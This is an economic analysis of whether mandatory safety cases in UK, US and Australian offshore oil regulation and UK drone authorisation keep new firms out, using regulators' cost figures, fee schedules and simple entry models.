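# Do safety case requirements protect established firms from new competitors?

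## What a safety case is, and why it might keep new firms out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system or operation is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In several industries, including offshore oil and nuclear power, a company may not begin a hazardous operation until a regulator has examined and accepted its safety case. The company legally responsible for the hazard and the safety case is called the duty holder.

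Critics argue that preparing a safety case costs a small company about as much as a large one and requires specialists who are hard to find. They say the requirement therefore shuts out new firms and gives established firms a reason to welcome it. The same concern arises over proposals to require safety cases from developers of advanced AI. To judge the argument, we need to know what preparing a safety case involves in practice and decide what counts as "shutting out" a firm, which economists have disagreed about since the 1950s.

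### Piper Alpha and the 1992 regulations

The British offshore oil industry is a good example because the duty there has a clear starting point. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry. Hansard (1990), the official record of parliamentary debates, contains the summary that the energy secretary, John Wakeham, gave when Cullen's report appeared on 12 November 1990. Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, and the government had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of the deficiencies they found, but Cullen thought the system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed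 safety.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, chiefly that every operator should formally assess the safety of each installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. No new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over offshore safety regulation after the inquiry, and *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993. Existing installations had a transitional period, but from 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate any installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

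### What the document contains

Part of a safety case describes the platform, including scale diagrams, the maximum number of people on it, and the pipelines that could cause a major accident. The harder part is demonstrating that the risks are controlled. Under the current law, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the duty holder must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and chosen suitable measures to control the risk. It must also show that its management system is adequate and that it has arranged independent audits of that system. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, stresses the word "case" because the company has to argue to the regulator, explaining how it looked for hazards and why it picked one control over another.

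A safety management system is the set of policies, procedures, records and audits a company uses to control its hazards. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written when Barrell ran HSE's offshore division, describes it as the heart of the safety case.

Quantitative risk assessment, or QRA, is the numerical estimation of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. HSE's evaluation gives an idea of what comes out of it. HSE took thirteen safety cases with enough numbers in them to compare, and the estimates implied four deaths a year across the thirteen installations before the planned improvements and 1.19 a year afterwards. (These are calculated risks. Nobody had counted fewer deaths.)

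ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A duty holder must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and must show that this point has been reached. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two examples: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Most decisions fall between these, and HSE acknowledges that no simple formula settles them. Where good practice already exists, HSE mostly compares the duty holder's measures with it. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the duty holder has to argue from first principles.

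ALARP is an example of goal-based regulation, which sets the result a firm must achieve and leaves the firm to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive regulation specifies the required equipment or actions. Before Piper Alpha, North Sea regulation was mostly prescriptive. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) described it as rigid rules applied equally to all installations and enforced by inspection. The move to goal-based regulation was never total. Cullen expected some detailed rules to survive, and Hopkins calls it a misconception that a safety case regime abandons prescription. Goal-based regulation can help a new firm by allowing an unfamiliar design that a prescriptive rule might forbid, but it also requires the firm to work out and defend its own reasoning, which a firm following a checklist does not have to do.

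### Who writes it, who accepts it, and when it must change

The safety case is written by the duty holder, who is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig and may hire help. Unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period, an operator must send it the case at least six months before production starts, and a rig owner at least three months before moving the rig into position to work. The regulator for oil and gas is now HSE acting jointly with the responsible government minister.

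Acceptance has a narrow legal meaning in the 1992 regulations. HSE accepts a safety case when it tells the company that it is satisfied with the document's argument on health and safety. The two usually debate the case first. HSE sends the company written notes of its concerns, graded by severity. By the end of March 1995, it had issued 13 notes on matters that companies had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on matters that might prevent it.

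A company must keep its safety case up to date after HSE accepts it. Under the 1992 regulations, it had to resubmit the case every three years, but rules that took effect in April 2006 let a case last for the life of the installation, as the law firm CMS explains in *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*. The company must still review the whole case at least every five years and, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. To make a material change to the installation, it must revise the case, normally submit the revision three months ahead, and wait for HSE to accept that part. HSE can also order revisions. If it finds them unacceptable, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

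### Fixed costs, sunk costs and two meanings of "barrier"

A fixed cost, unlike a variable cost, does not rise with a firm's output. The analysis behind a platform's safety case looks like a fixed cost, since it takes roughly the same effort whether the platform runs at half or full capacity. *Deconstructing entry barriers* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, defines sunk costs as fixed costs that a firm cannot recover even if it withdraws from the market. A company that writes a safety case for a platform and then abandons the project cannot recover the money it spent on the safety case.

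Both the 1992 and the 2015 regulations treat anything a previous duty holder did to comply as done by its successor. A company that sells a platform can therefore pass on its accepted safety case, and presumably charge for it. The buyer doesn't have to write a case from scratch, though it would still have to revise whatever the case says about the old owner's management. This means a newcomer to the North Sea that buys a platform faces a much smaller task than one that builds its own.

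Economists have two main definitions of a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, who published the first thorough study of the subject in 1956, counted any advantage that lets established firms keep their prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting newcomers. In 1968, George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers must bear and established firms do not.

A safety case duty that falls equally on every firm can be a barrier to entry under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's. In an invented example, a safety case and its upkeep cost every firm £20 million a year, all other costs come to £10 a unit, and customers buy 10 million units a year. One established firm supplies them all, at an average cost of £12. A newcomer that expected to win half the market would spread the same £20 million over 5 million units, for an average cost of £14. The established firm can therefore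 charge £13 and make £10 million a year above its costs without attracting a newcomer, which is a barrier in Bain's sense. Stigler would answer that both firms face the same costs and the established firm just sells more. Truth on the Market's *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (2023) makes the general point that economies of scale may be a barrier for Bain but not for Stigler, if the newcomer has access to the same technology.

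The example assumes that the newcomer expects to win only half the market. If it could win every customer by charging a little less, its average cost would also be £12 and the established firm would no longer be protected.

Competition authorities have not settled what counts as a barrier either. A roundtable at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the question had "never been universally resolved". Critics of safety cases mostly rely on Bain's meaning, since they usually argue that the same duty weighs more heavily on a small firm. But in some places the duty was not the same for every firm, and there Stigler's test is also relevant.

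During the transition to safety cases, existing platforms could keep earning money until November 1995 while their operators wrote them, whereas Cullen wanted new platforms to wait until their safety cases were accepted. Existing platforms also benefit from how HSE applies the requirement to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE accepts that upgrading older plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, but a new platform gets no such allowance. The ALARP allowance favours old platforms, though not necessarily established firms, because an established company building its tenth platform must also meet the modern standard, and a newcomer can buy an old platform.

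Established firms also faced a cost that a newcomer with a new design could avoid. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990) reported that the largest future expense would be bringing accommodation units on older platforms up to the required standard. In HSE's sample of thirteen installations, three of the older platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the estimated reduction in risk. On Stigler's definition, such retrofitting costs favour the newcomer.

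### The complaint as four claims

The complaint combines four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

1. The cost of a safety case is large, and most of it is fixed.
2. The expertise it requires is scarce, and established firms hold it.
3. Fewer firms enter the market as a result.
4. Established firms support the duty for that reason.

Testing the claim about cost requires figures from firms of different sizes that separate the cost of writing and maintaining the safety case from the cost of making the installation safer. The claim holds if the cost of the safety case is nearly the same for small and large producers and is large compared with the other costs of starting up. It fails if that cost rises in proportion to the number of installations, or if it is trivial compared with the price of a platform. An industry total such as HSE's estimate of £1.2 billion to £1.4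 billion by the end of 1995 cannot settle the question, because it includes remedial work on the installations and does not show how the cost was divided among firms. The interviews for HSE's evaluation, with managers at 21 duty holders, provide evidence on both sides. Managers commonly found the process too bureaucratic, and the problem was worse for smaller companies. But one manager objected to writing a separate case for each of several installations even though some were identical in design, a cost that rises with the number of installations.

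The claim about expertise requires both that expertise is scarce and that established firms hold it. Rising pay and unfilled posts would be signs of scarcity. There were some such signs in 1990, when Wakeham told Parliament that the government had raised its offshore safety staff's pay by 23 per cent and still faced stiff competition for their skills. To show that established firms hold the expertise, one would have to find newcomers who could not hire or buy it. A working market in consultants would be strong evidence against that. HSE's evaluation found that companies already operating in the North Sea often gave the QRA to outside contractors, mainly because they lacked the expertise or resources themselves.

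The claim that fewer firms enter matters most for competition and is probably the hardest to test. The best evidence would compare the change in entry after the duty began with the change in a similar industry or country without one. It would count firms that entered by acquisition as well as those that built new facilities. A fall in entry only in the industry under the duty, sharpest among small firms, would support the claim, while no fall relative to the comparison would count against it. An absence of newcomers is weak evidence on its own because, as Oxera points out, a lack of entry into an industry with low profits is consistent with active competition among the firms already there. Oxera also advises caution, at least in merger inquiries, about asking potential rivals whether they intend to enter, because they may know that their answers affect the decision.

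Support from established firms is easy to find. The UK offshore operators' association welcomed the Cullen report and had proposed formal safety assessments to the inquiry. But firms that had just watched a competitor's platform burn had other reasons to want better regulation, so their support alone is almost no evidence that they wanted to keep rivals out. Large firms lobbying against relief for small ones, or internal papers that mention the effect on rivals, would be better evidence. The claim about motive would look weak if small firms backed the duty as warmly as large ones, or if the largest firms fought it. It could be true even if safety cases don't keep competitors out, since firms may mistakenly believe that they do.

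## What safety cases cost, and which costs grow with the firm

Suppose one company operates ten platforms, another operates one, and every platform's safety case costs about the same to write. The larger company spends ten times as much in total but the same amount per platform, so it gains an advantage only where it can do a piece of work once and use it on all ten. Costs that are fixed per platform make small fields less attractive to every company. The complaint that safety cases keep out newcomers has more to do with costs that are fixed per company, because these are a particular burden on small companies.

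The parts of the cost depend on different things:

| Part of the cost | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and drafting | The installation, though identical designs can share some of the work |
| Physical changes | The installation, especially its age and layout |
| Safety management system | The company, plus the number of sites and workers the system covers |
| Audits of that system | The company, with a smaller increase for extra sites |
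| Regulator's fees | In Britain, the hours inspectors spend on an installation; in Australia, a charge per facility and another per operator |
| Periodic revision | The installation, and how often the company changes it |

None of these costs rises directly with output, so they weigh more on each barrel from a less productive platform.

### What North Sea companies spent

The most detailed British figures come from a University of Aberdeen survey for HSE's 1995 evaluation. The researchers surveyed 21 duty holders, 16 oil and gas companies and five owners of mobile drilling rigs, and 19 of them supplied cost data. The survey covered only spending beyond normal operations. The researchers also tried to separate the cost of the safety case regulations from the cost of everything else that followed Piper Alpha, but many of the companies found this very difficult.

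| Spending by 19 companies, 1992–95 | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases for existing installations | 102.1 | 10.5% |
| Safety cases for new installations | 26.3 | 2.7% |
| Modifications, revisions and abandonments | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| Physical work on installations | 779.6 | 80.3% |
| Internal costs | 56.7 | 5.8% |
| Other | 0.3 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 971.0 | |

Preparing the documents cost £134.5 million, about 14 per cent of the total. If the rest of the industry divided its spending in the same way, the industry total (£1,189 million to £1,355 million at 1995 prices) was about seven times what the industry spent on preparing documents.

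The companies spent most of the money on physical work, including £201.7 million on temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter from fire and smoke, and £120.5 million on moving or separating living quarters. These costs depend on the installation. A newcomer building a platform would also have to provide a refuge, but could include it in the design.

HSE's assessors prompted changes that cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. In one case, the owner of a drilling rig had not shown that the risks to its crew were tolerable and had not committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The safety case requirement reduced the supply of rigs there, but because of the rig's condition rather than the expense of preparing a safety case.

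Prescriptive rules can be expensive too. Between 1988 and 1992 the same 19 companies spent £465.4 million on emergency shutdown valves, which separate regulations required from 1989. That is more than three times what they spent preparing safety cases. If a government replaced safety cases with detailed equipment rules, a newcomer would save on analysis but might well pay more for hardware.

The internal costs are the closest thing in the survey to a cost per company. They totalled £56.7 million, including £27.5 million for management systems, £14.3 million for safety departments and £9.9 million for training. This total is almost certainly too low, because only six of the oil companies counted the time of managers and senior executives. The researchers thought the industry might have spent about another £100 million on that time. Even if the 19 companies had spent all of that £100 million,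 internal costs would still be less than 15 per cent of their spending.

Some of that management time depended on the number of installations. For drilling companies, the researchers estimated about £12 million of unrecorded cost, or roughly £140,000 per safety case, assuming around 85 cases.

A large company could spread the cost of its management system over more platforms. Three of the large oil companies said they had applied a safety case approach worldwide. A company with platforms in several countries can develop its procedures once and adapt them, while a newcomer with a single North Sea platform has nowhere else to use them. Many established companies also had a management system before the regulations. Only about a third of the 21 said they had developed theirs in response to the regulations.

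The survey is weakest on small companies, which are the ones the complaint is about. Three smaller companies could not take part because their managers were short of time. This suggests that management time was scarce in small companies, but not what their safety cases cost. The researchers used separate averages for large, medium and small companies to estimate missing figures for management time, but HSE published the spending of all 19 companies as one total and did not say how many safety cases it covered. We therefore cannot use the survey to work out the cost per case, or whether small companies paid more per installation than large ones.

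### Identical rigs and repeated submissions

The manager who complained about writing separate safety cases for identical installations had a reasonable point about cost. Two rigs of the same design share most of their fire, explosion and stability hazards, so the second analysis should add little, although the crews, equipment condition and working locations may differ. The owner could presumably reuse much of the first document, but British law required a case for each installation, and HSE had to assess each one.

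This requirement probably reduced the advantage of owning a fleet. If HSE had allowed one case for five identical rigs, their owner could have divided the cost by five, while a competitor with one rig would have paid all of it. Australia is more generous to fleet owners in this respect. There a single safety case can cover several facilities, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Levies Policy* (2025). (NOPSEMA is the Australian offshore safety and environmental regulator.)

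Operators also pay for revisions to each installation's safety case. The original British rules required resubmission every three years, so a platform that operated for 30 years would have needed a first safety case and nine resubmissions. Since the 2005 regulations ended routine resubmission, it needs a first case and at least five thorough reviews, plus revisions for any material changes. A review still takes work, and HSE charges for its inspectors' time, but the operator no longer has to get the whole document accepted again.

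Companies with many platforms saved the most in total from this change. The saving per barrel was probably greatest on platforms with low output, because the old cost of resubmission did not shrink with production. The Aberdeen figures end before the first round of resubmissions, so they can't be used to estimate that saving.

### Management systems and audits in the United States

American figures show the differences between firms better, though they concern a narrower duty. Since November 2011, companies operating in US federal waters have had to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). They must analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train workers, keep records and have the system audited, but they do not need a regulator to accept a safety case before they start work. SEMS costs therefore cover management systems and audits, but not the work of getting a safety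 case accepted.

BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the rule that created the duty, estimates its cost for operators at three levels of activity. BOEMRE, then the offshore regulator, expected a low-activity operator with no existing system to spend $147,000 setting one up and $80,000 a year maintaining it. A moderate-activity operator would spend $365,000 and then $225,000 a year. High-activity operators would spend $1,665,000 a year but nothing on setup, because they all already had a system.

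The largest operators have an advantage over a newcomer because they have already paid to set up their systems. On Stigler's definition this is not a barrier to entry, because the large operators also paid this cost, though earlier and voluntarily.

Some of the estimated costs rose much faster with an operator's level of activity than others. BOEMRE put the yearly cost of hazard analysis at $300,000 for a high-activity operator and $14,000 for a low-activity one, a ratio of 21 to 1. It put the cost of audits at $15,000 for a high-activity operator and $6,000 for a moderate- or low-activity one, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. These were a regulator's estimates, which it had raised after companies protested that the earlier ones were far too low. The pattern is still plausible, because a company must analyse the hazards of every platform, while an auditor can examine a sample.

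The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which later took over offshore safety, collected figures from eight companies. To turn these into unit costs, we need the number of platforms each kind of operator had. BOEMRE's *Draft Regulatory Impact Analysis for RIN 1010 AD73, Proposed Rule* (2011) gives average numbers of "complexes", meaning single platforms or groups of connected ones. The table combines both sets of figures.

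| | High activity | Moderate activity | Low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average complexes per operator, 2011 | 118 | 30 | 6 |
| Hours a year maintaining the system | 11,926 | 4,195 | 371 |
| Hours per complex | 101 | 140 | 62 |
| Cost of an audit every three years | $400,000 | $135,000 | $54,167 |
| Audit cost per complex | $3,390 | $4,500 | $9,028 |

A high-activity operator spent about 32 times as many hours on its system as a low-activity one but had only about 20 times as many complexes, so it spent more hours per complex. We would expect the opposite if most of the work were the same for every company regardless of size. Audit costs better support the complaint that small firms bear a heavier burden. The largest operators paid about seven times as much for an audit as the smallest, but the smallest paid 2.7 times as much per complex.

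We can also roughly estimate the cost per barrel. BSEE's estimates of pay imply an average of about $112 an hour. BSEE's own figure is $209, which is more than it estimated for any single job, because it weighted six pay rates by percentages that add up to 187. At $112 an hour, a low-activity operator would spend about $60,000 a year on maintaining its system and on a third of an audit. That would be 6 cents a barrel if it produced a million barrels a year, and 60 cents if it produced 100,000.

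BOEMRE defines high-activity operators as those that produced more than 10 million barrels of oil equivalent. If that is a yearly figure, their cost for the same items would be at most about 15 cents a barrel. The smallest producers therefore seem to pay more per barrel, even though they don't spend more hours per complex. None of these amounts looks large compared with the price of oil.

These calculations rest on very little data. The average of 11,926 hours comes from only two companies. Chevron reported 23,780 hours and Fieldwood reported 72, fewer than any of the three small companies. Without Fieldwood, the ratio between the largest and smallest operators would be 64 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. The $400,000 audit figure comes from Fieldwood alone, because Chevron gave none.

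BSEE may also have counted some audits twice. It asked companies what they would customarily spend on an audit and how much its own rules added, then summed the two answers. Fieldwood answered $200,000 to both questions, and two other companies also gave the same figure for both. They may have meant that the audit cost twice that figure, or they may have reported a single payment twice. If Fieldwood's audit cost $200,000 in total, large operators would have a greater advantage than the table suggests.

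Of the customary and additional hours, only the additional hours result from the rules. The three small companies reported 160, 160 and 230 additional hours a year for maintaining their systems. That was about half of their total, compared with just under a quarter for Chevron and for the three moderate-activity companies. The larger companies were apparently already doing more of the required work for their own reasons. But small and moderate operators reported almost the same number of additional hours per complex, about 31, which again suggests that the added work depends more on the number of platforms than on the number of companies.

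The comparison has other weaknesses. The counts of complexes are several years older than the hours, and the number of operators fell considerably in between. BOEMRE counted about 130 in 2011, including 25 inactive ones. BSEE's later calculations used 64, and the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Oil and Gas Well-Workover Operations* (2025) gives about 60. An operator's level of offshore activity also doesn't always match its size as a company. In 2011, four of the 13 high-activity operators had fewer than 500 employees, while 18 of the 76 low-activity operators were large companies.

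BSEE's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Safety and Environmental Management*, published in July 2024, gives a national total of 1,487,634 hours a year, close to the 1,477,349 in the earlier worksheet that BSEE calculated from the eight companies. The non-labour costs differ by four dollars. The 2024 notice doesn't independently confirm the worksheet, because it repeats the figure of 11,926 hours and evidently draws on the same estimates.

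The national total, which averages about 23,000 hours per operator, is a poor guide to the burden on small companies because more than a third of it comes from Fieldwood's answer alone. About 41 per cent of the hours in the worksheet are for job safety analyses, in which a crew works through the hazards of a task before starting it. The eight companies reported 75,444 additional hours of this work between them, of which Fieldwood reported 69,000 and the three small companies reported 12, 137 and 815. BSEE applied the eight-company average, 9,431 hours, to all 64 operators.

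### What regulators charge

Regulators' fees are easier to compare because the prices are public. In Britain, HSE charges the duty holder for the time its inspectors spend on each installation. The offshore rate rose from £322 to £332 an hour on 1 April 2026, according to HSE (2026). HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) gives examples of how long it took to assess safety cases for new installations. At the current rate, they would cost:

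| New installation | Hours | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gas platform with no permanent crew | 133 | £44,000 |
| Deep-water drilling rig | 281 | £93,000 |
| Two linked platforms, 48,000 barrels of oil a day | 629 | £209,000 |
| Floating production unit, up to 60,000 barrels a day | 814 | £270,000 |
| Novel cylindrical production and storage vessel, 30,000 barrels a day | 1,110 | £369,000 |

Higher output clearly does not always mean a higher charge. HSE spent over a third more time on the novel vessel than on the floating production unit, which could produce twice as much oil. The vessel's unusual design may explain the difference, but the vessel also stored oil and loaded it onto tankers, so this one comparison can't show whether the design was the cause. Simple installations were much cheaper. A newcomer starting with a platform that has no permanent crew would pay about an eighth as much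 as the novel vessel's owner.

These fees are too small to keep many companies out of offshore oil. The assessment would cost about 1.2 pence a barrel for the floating unit and 3.4 pence for the novel vessel if spread over one year at full production. Inspection can cost more in the long run. A typical visit takes three inspectors 30 working days in total, or about £74,000 at the current rate, and HSE inspects an installation up to twice a year. The environmental regulator that works alongside HSE recovers its costs separately.

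Inexperienced companies could pay more than experienced ones, even though HSE charges both the same hourly rate. HSE warns that its effort depends on the quality of the safety case, so a company that submits a poor one can expect to pay for more of the inspectors' time. HSE gives brief general advice for free but charges for detailed discussion of a particular case. A newcomer probably needs more of this discussion than a company submitting its tenth case.

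Australia separates a charge per company from a charge per facility. Under NOPSEMA's policy, an operator pays an amount for each facility, based on the type of facility, plus no more than one amount for its safety management system (the "SMS amount"). The SMS amount dates back at least to the Federal Register of Legislative Instruments (2009), which defined it as a charge that could apply to one or more of an operator's facilities. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Regulatory Levies) Regulations 2022* (2022) still include a provision for a person already liable to pay it.

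Older prices show how this can favour a fleet. In IMCA's *NOPSEMA 2012 Review of Cost Recovery Arrangements* (2012), the marine contractors' association IMCA reported that from January 2013 the SMS amount for a mobile facility would be A$100,000 and the "unit value" A$31,000. NOPSEMA rates an accommodation vessel at 3. If the facility charge is the rating multiplied by the unit value, as the terms suggest, the levy at those prices would have been:

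- A$193,000 for an operator with one accommodation vessel, made up of A$93,000 for the vessel and A$100,000 for the management system.
- A$565,000 for an operator with five, or A$113,000 per vessel.

The operator with one vessel would have paid 71 per cent more per vessel. The regulator created this fixed cost per company when it designed the levy. The British system has no equivalent charge. But Australia lets operators of mobile facilities reclaim part of the levy for days when a facility does not operate in its waters, which helps a company that works there only occasionally.

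A fee that is minor for an oil company can be a serious expense for a company that flies drones. In Britain, drone operators may need authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) for flights that go beyond the standard rules. They must use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) to assess the risks of the operation and provide evidence that they have controlled them. SORA assigns each operation a level from 1 to 6, and higher levels require more evidence.

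The CAA's *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation* lists fixed charges for an initial application in 2026/27, from £2,422 at level 1 to £17,300 at levels 5 and 6. The authorisation lasts 12 months. Further assessment time can cost another £346 an hour. Under the scheme of charges it issued in March, the CAA (2026) can also recover third-party costs.

The CAA's hourly rate is slightly higher than HSE's offshore rate, so an hour of a regulator's time costs a drone company about as much as it costs an oil company, and the drone company has far less revenue to pay for it. The CAA's fixed charges are all exact multiples of its hourly rate, from 7 hours at level 1 to 50 hours at the top level. (The published parts of the level 3 charge add up to £10,407, but the stated total is £10,380. That total is exactly 30 hours' work, so the mistake is probably in one of the parts.)

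Suppose a small operator buys a £5,000 drone and needs a level 2 authorisation, which costs £3,806. The fee is three-quarters of the drone's price, and the authorisation expires after a year. If the operator does 20 jobs that year, the fee adds £190 to each. A competitor that does 400 jobs under one authorisation pays less than £10 per job. The fee depends on the level of the operation, not the number of flights, so the advantage of size is much clearer here than in the offshore figures.

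How much work one authorisation covers therefore matters a lot. ARPAS-UK, a drone trade association, objected to the previous year's fee increases, when a level 2 authorisation cost £3,495. It argued that authorisations covering many sites must be accessible and affordable, because one annual authorisation gives an operator certainty. If operators needed a separate authorisation for every site, their total fees would grow with the business, as an oil company's do when it adds platforms. Large operators would lose some of their advantage, but a small operator with several customers would also have to pay the fee several times.

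## How a fixed cost reduces the number of firms

A firm enters a market only if it expects to earn enough to cover its fixed cost, F. Its margin (the price minus the cost of producing one more unit) multiplied by the number of units it expects to sell must be at least F. A drone operator that pays £3,806 a year for its authorisation and earns £50 a job after other expenses needs 77 jobs a year to cover the authorisation, so it will not enter if it expects only 60.

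Each new firm lowers the price and the margin and takes some customers from the others, which leaves less for the next firm to earn. Firms stop entering when the next one could not cover the fixed cost F, so a higher F results in fewer firms.

### The standard model

*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) describes the usual model of entry with a fixed cost, F. Firms first decide whether to enter and pay F. Those that enter then choose how much to produce, each taking the others' output as given (Cournot competition).

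Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total output of all firms, and each unit costs c to produce. If a firm produces one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit but lowers the price of everything it already sells by b. It therefore expands until its margin equals b times its own output. With n identical firms, each produces (a − c)/[b(n + 1)] at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two and subtracting the fixed cost gives each firm's profit:

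(a − c)²/[b(n + 1)²] − F

Firms keep entering until this reaches zero, so the number of firms is:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

If the answer is not a whole number, we round it down. The table shows the results when a − c is 100 and b is 1, with all amounts of money per year.

| | F = 100 | F = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 9 | 4 |
| Output per firm | 10 | 20 |
| Total output | 90 | 80 |
| Price minus unit cost | 10 | 20 |
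| Earnings per firm before the fixed cost | 100 | 400 |

The higher fixed cost removes five of the nine firms and doubles the margin, so customers pay more and buy less. But the four remaining firms make no more profit than the nine did, because the extra margin only just covers the extra fixed cost. If every firm has to pay for a safety case, then in this model, established firms have no reason to want the requirement.

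The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Polo also gives profit formulas for two models in which firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. If we set each model up to support nine firms and then quadruple F, five firms remain in the model where each competes mainly with its nearest neighbours, and three remain in the model where customers choose among all the firms and have partly random tastes.

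In the Cournot model, the number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to fixed cost, so a market with four times as many customers would support nine firms even at F = 400. A safety case requirement introduced while an industry is growing quickly may therefore slow the increase in firms without reducing their number.

### Exempting the firms already there

Suppose four firms have entered. A fifth would earn 10,000/36, or about 278, before its fixed cost. It enters if F is 100 and stays out if F is 400.

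Suppose the ordinary fixed cost is 100, a safety case adds 300, and the government exempts the four existing firms. A fifth firm still faces the full 400 and stays out. Each existing firm earns 400 before fixed costs, so it makes a profit of 300 with the exemption and would only break even without it. This is a barrier to entry even on Stigler's narrow definition, because the newcomer faces a cost that the existing firms never had to pay.

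In this example, the fifth firm stays out whether or not the other four are exempt from the cost. Schmalensee (2004) argues more generally, in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, that entry depends on the sunk cost the newcomer would have to pay, regardless of what established firms once paid. The exemption does determine whether the established firms profit from the newcomer's absence.

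An exemption can also keep firms in business. Suppose nine firms are already in the market when the duty begins. If they all had to pay 400 a year, five would leave and the margin would rise to 20. If the government exempts them, all nine can stay and the margin remains 10, so customers are better off for a while. But newcomers must still pay, so firms that later close will not be replaced until only three are left. With six left, for example, a newcomer would earn about 156 before its fixed cost of 400.

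*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) reviews American rules that are stricter for newer plants, cars and buildings. Such rules have reasonable justifications, since pollution controls are often cheaper to install in a new plant than to add to an old one, and changing the rules for an existing plant can seem unfair. But the rules make new equipment more expensive, which gives owners a reason to keep old equipment longer. If the old equipment is dirtier, stricter standards for new equipment can increase pollution for a time. Exempting old platforms from safety requirements could similarly prolong the use of the more dangerous ones.

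British offshore law avoided most of this problem because its exemption for existing platforms was temporary. Only the ALARP allowance for older plant remains. Stavins points out that rules that are stricter for new plant usually apply to an existing firm's expansion as well as to new firms. An established company therefore gains most from them if it doesn't plan to build anything.

### Sharing one analysis across several sites

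A company with several similar sites can gain an advantage even without an exemption. Suppose the analysis that applies to all its sites costs £2 million and is done once, and the remaining safety case work costs £0.5 million per site.

| Sites | Total cost | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
| 2 | £3 million | £1.5 million |
| 5 | £4.5 million | £0.9 million |
| 10 | £7 million | £0.7 million |

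The company with ten sites pays £1.8 million less per site than the company with one. The gap grows to £2 million when an established company and a newcomer each open a new site. The established company has already done the common analysis, so it pays only £0.5 million, while the newcomer pays £2.5 million.

If a site would earn £1.5 million over its life after all costs except the safety case, the established company would gain £1 million by opening it and a newcomer would lose £1 million. A newcomer could break even with two such sites and make £1 million with three. It would therefore have to start with at least two sites to avoid a loss, which is harder for a company with little money and no track record.

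This matters more when a firm can share more of the analysis across its installations. The shared part may be smaller than in this example, since in the American figures for safety management systems, the largest operators spent more hours per platform complex than the smallest. The law can also limit sharing, as Britain's does by requiring a separate case for each installation.

Small companies can sometimes share the work too. If a consultancy or manufacturer did the £2 million of common analysis for a standard design and divided the cost among ten customers with one site each, each customer would pay £0.7 million in total, the same per site as the company with ten sites. The supplier would want a profit, so the price would be somewhat higher.

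### One-off costs, uncertain acceptance and borrowing

The fixed cost in the model is a yearly amount, so to compare a one-off cost with it, we have to spread the one-off cost over the years in which the firm hopes to recover it. A safety case that costs £2.5 million is equivalent to about £255,000 a year for 20 years at an interest rate of 8 per cent.

A one-off cost and a recurring cost with the same yearly value discourage a potential entrant equally, but they affect existing firms differently. A one-off cost is sunk, so a firm that has already paid it stays as long as it covers its other costs. A recurring cost, such as the upkeep of a management system, can drive out a firm that has operated for years. If the extra 300 in the earlier example were a yearly cost for everyone, five of the nine firms would leave. If it were a one-off cost of opening a new facility, all nine would stay and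 only newcomers would face it, much as if old facilities had been exempted.

The risk of rejection raises the effective cost of a safety case for a newcomer. If a firm spends S on its safety case, has a probability p of acceptance, and builds nothing until it gets an answer, it needs an expected profit after acceptance of at least S/p to cover that spending. With S at £2.5 million and an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, it needs £3.1 million. With a 50 per cent chance, it needs £5 million. An established company that knows what the regulator wants may have a better chance than a newcomer, which would make the effective cost of the same safety case lower.

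The risk is much more serious if the firm has to build before its safety case is accepted. Suppose it spends £300 million on a plant that would be worthless without acceptance. A 5 per cent chance of refusal raises the earnings it needs from a successful project by about £16 million, more than six times the cost of the safety case. This is an extreme example. HSE usually discusses its objections with the company, so the firm will more likely have to pay for changes, and the owner of a mobile rig can move it to another country.

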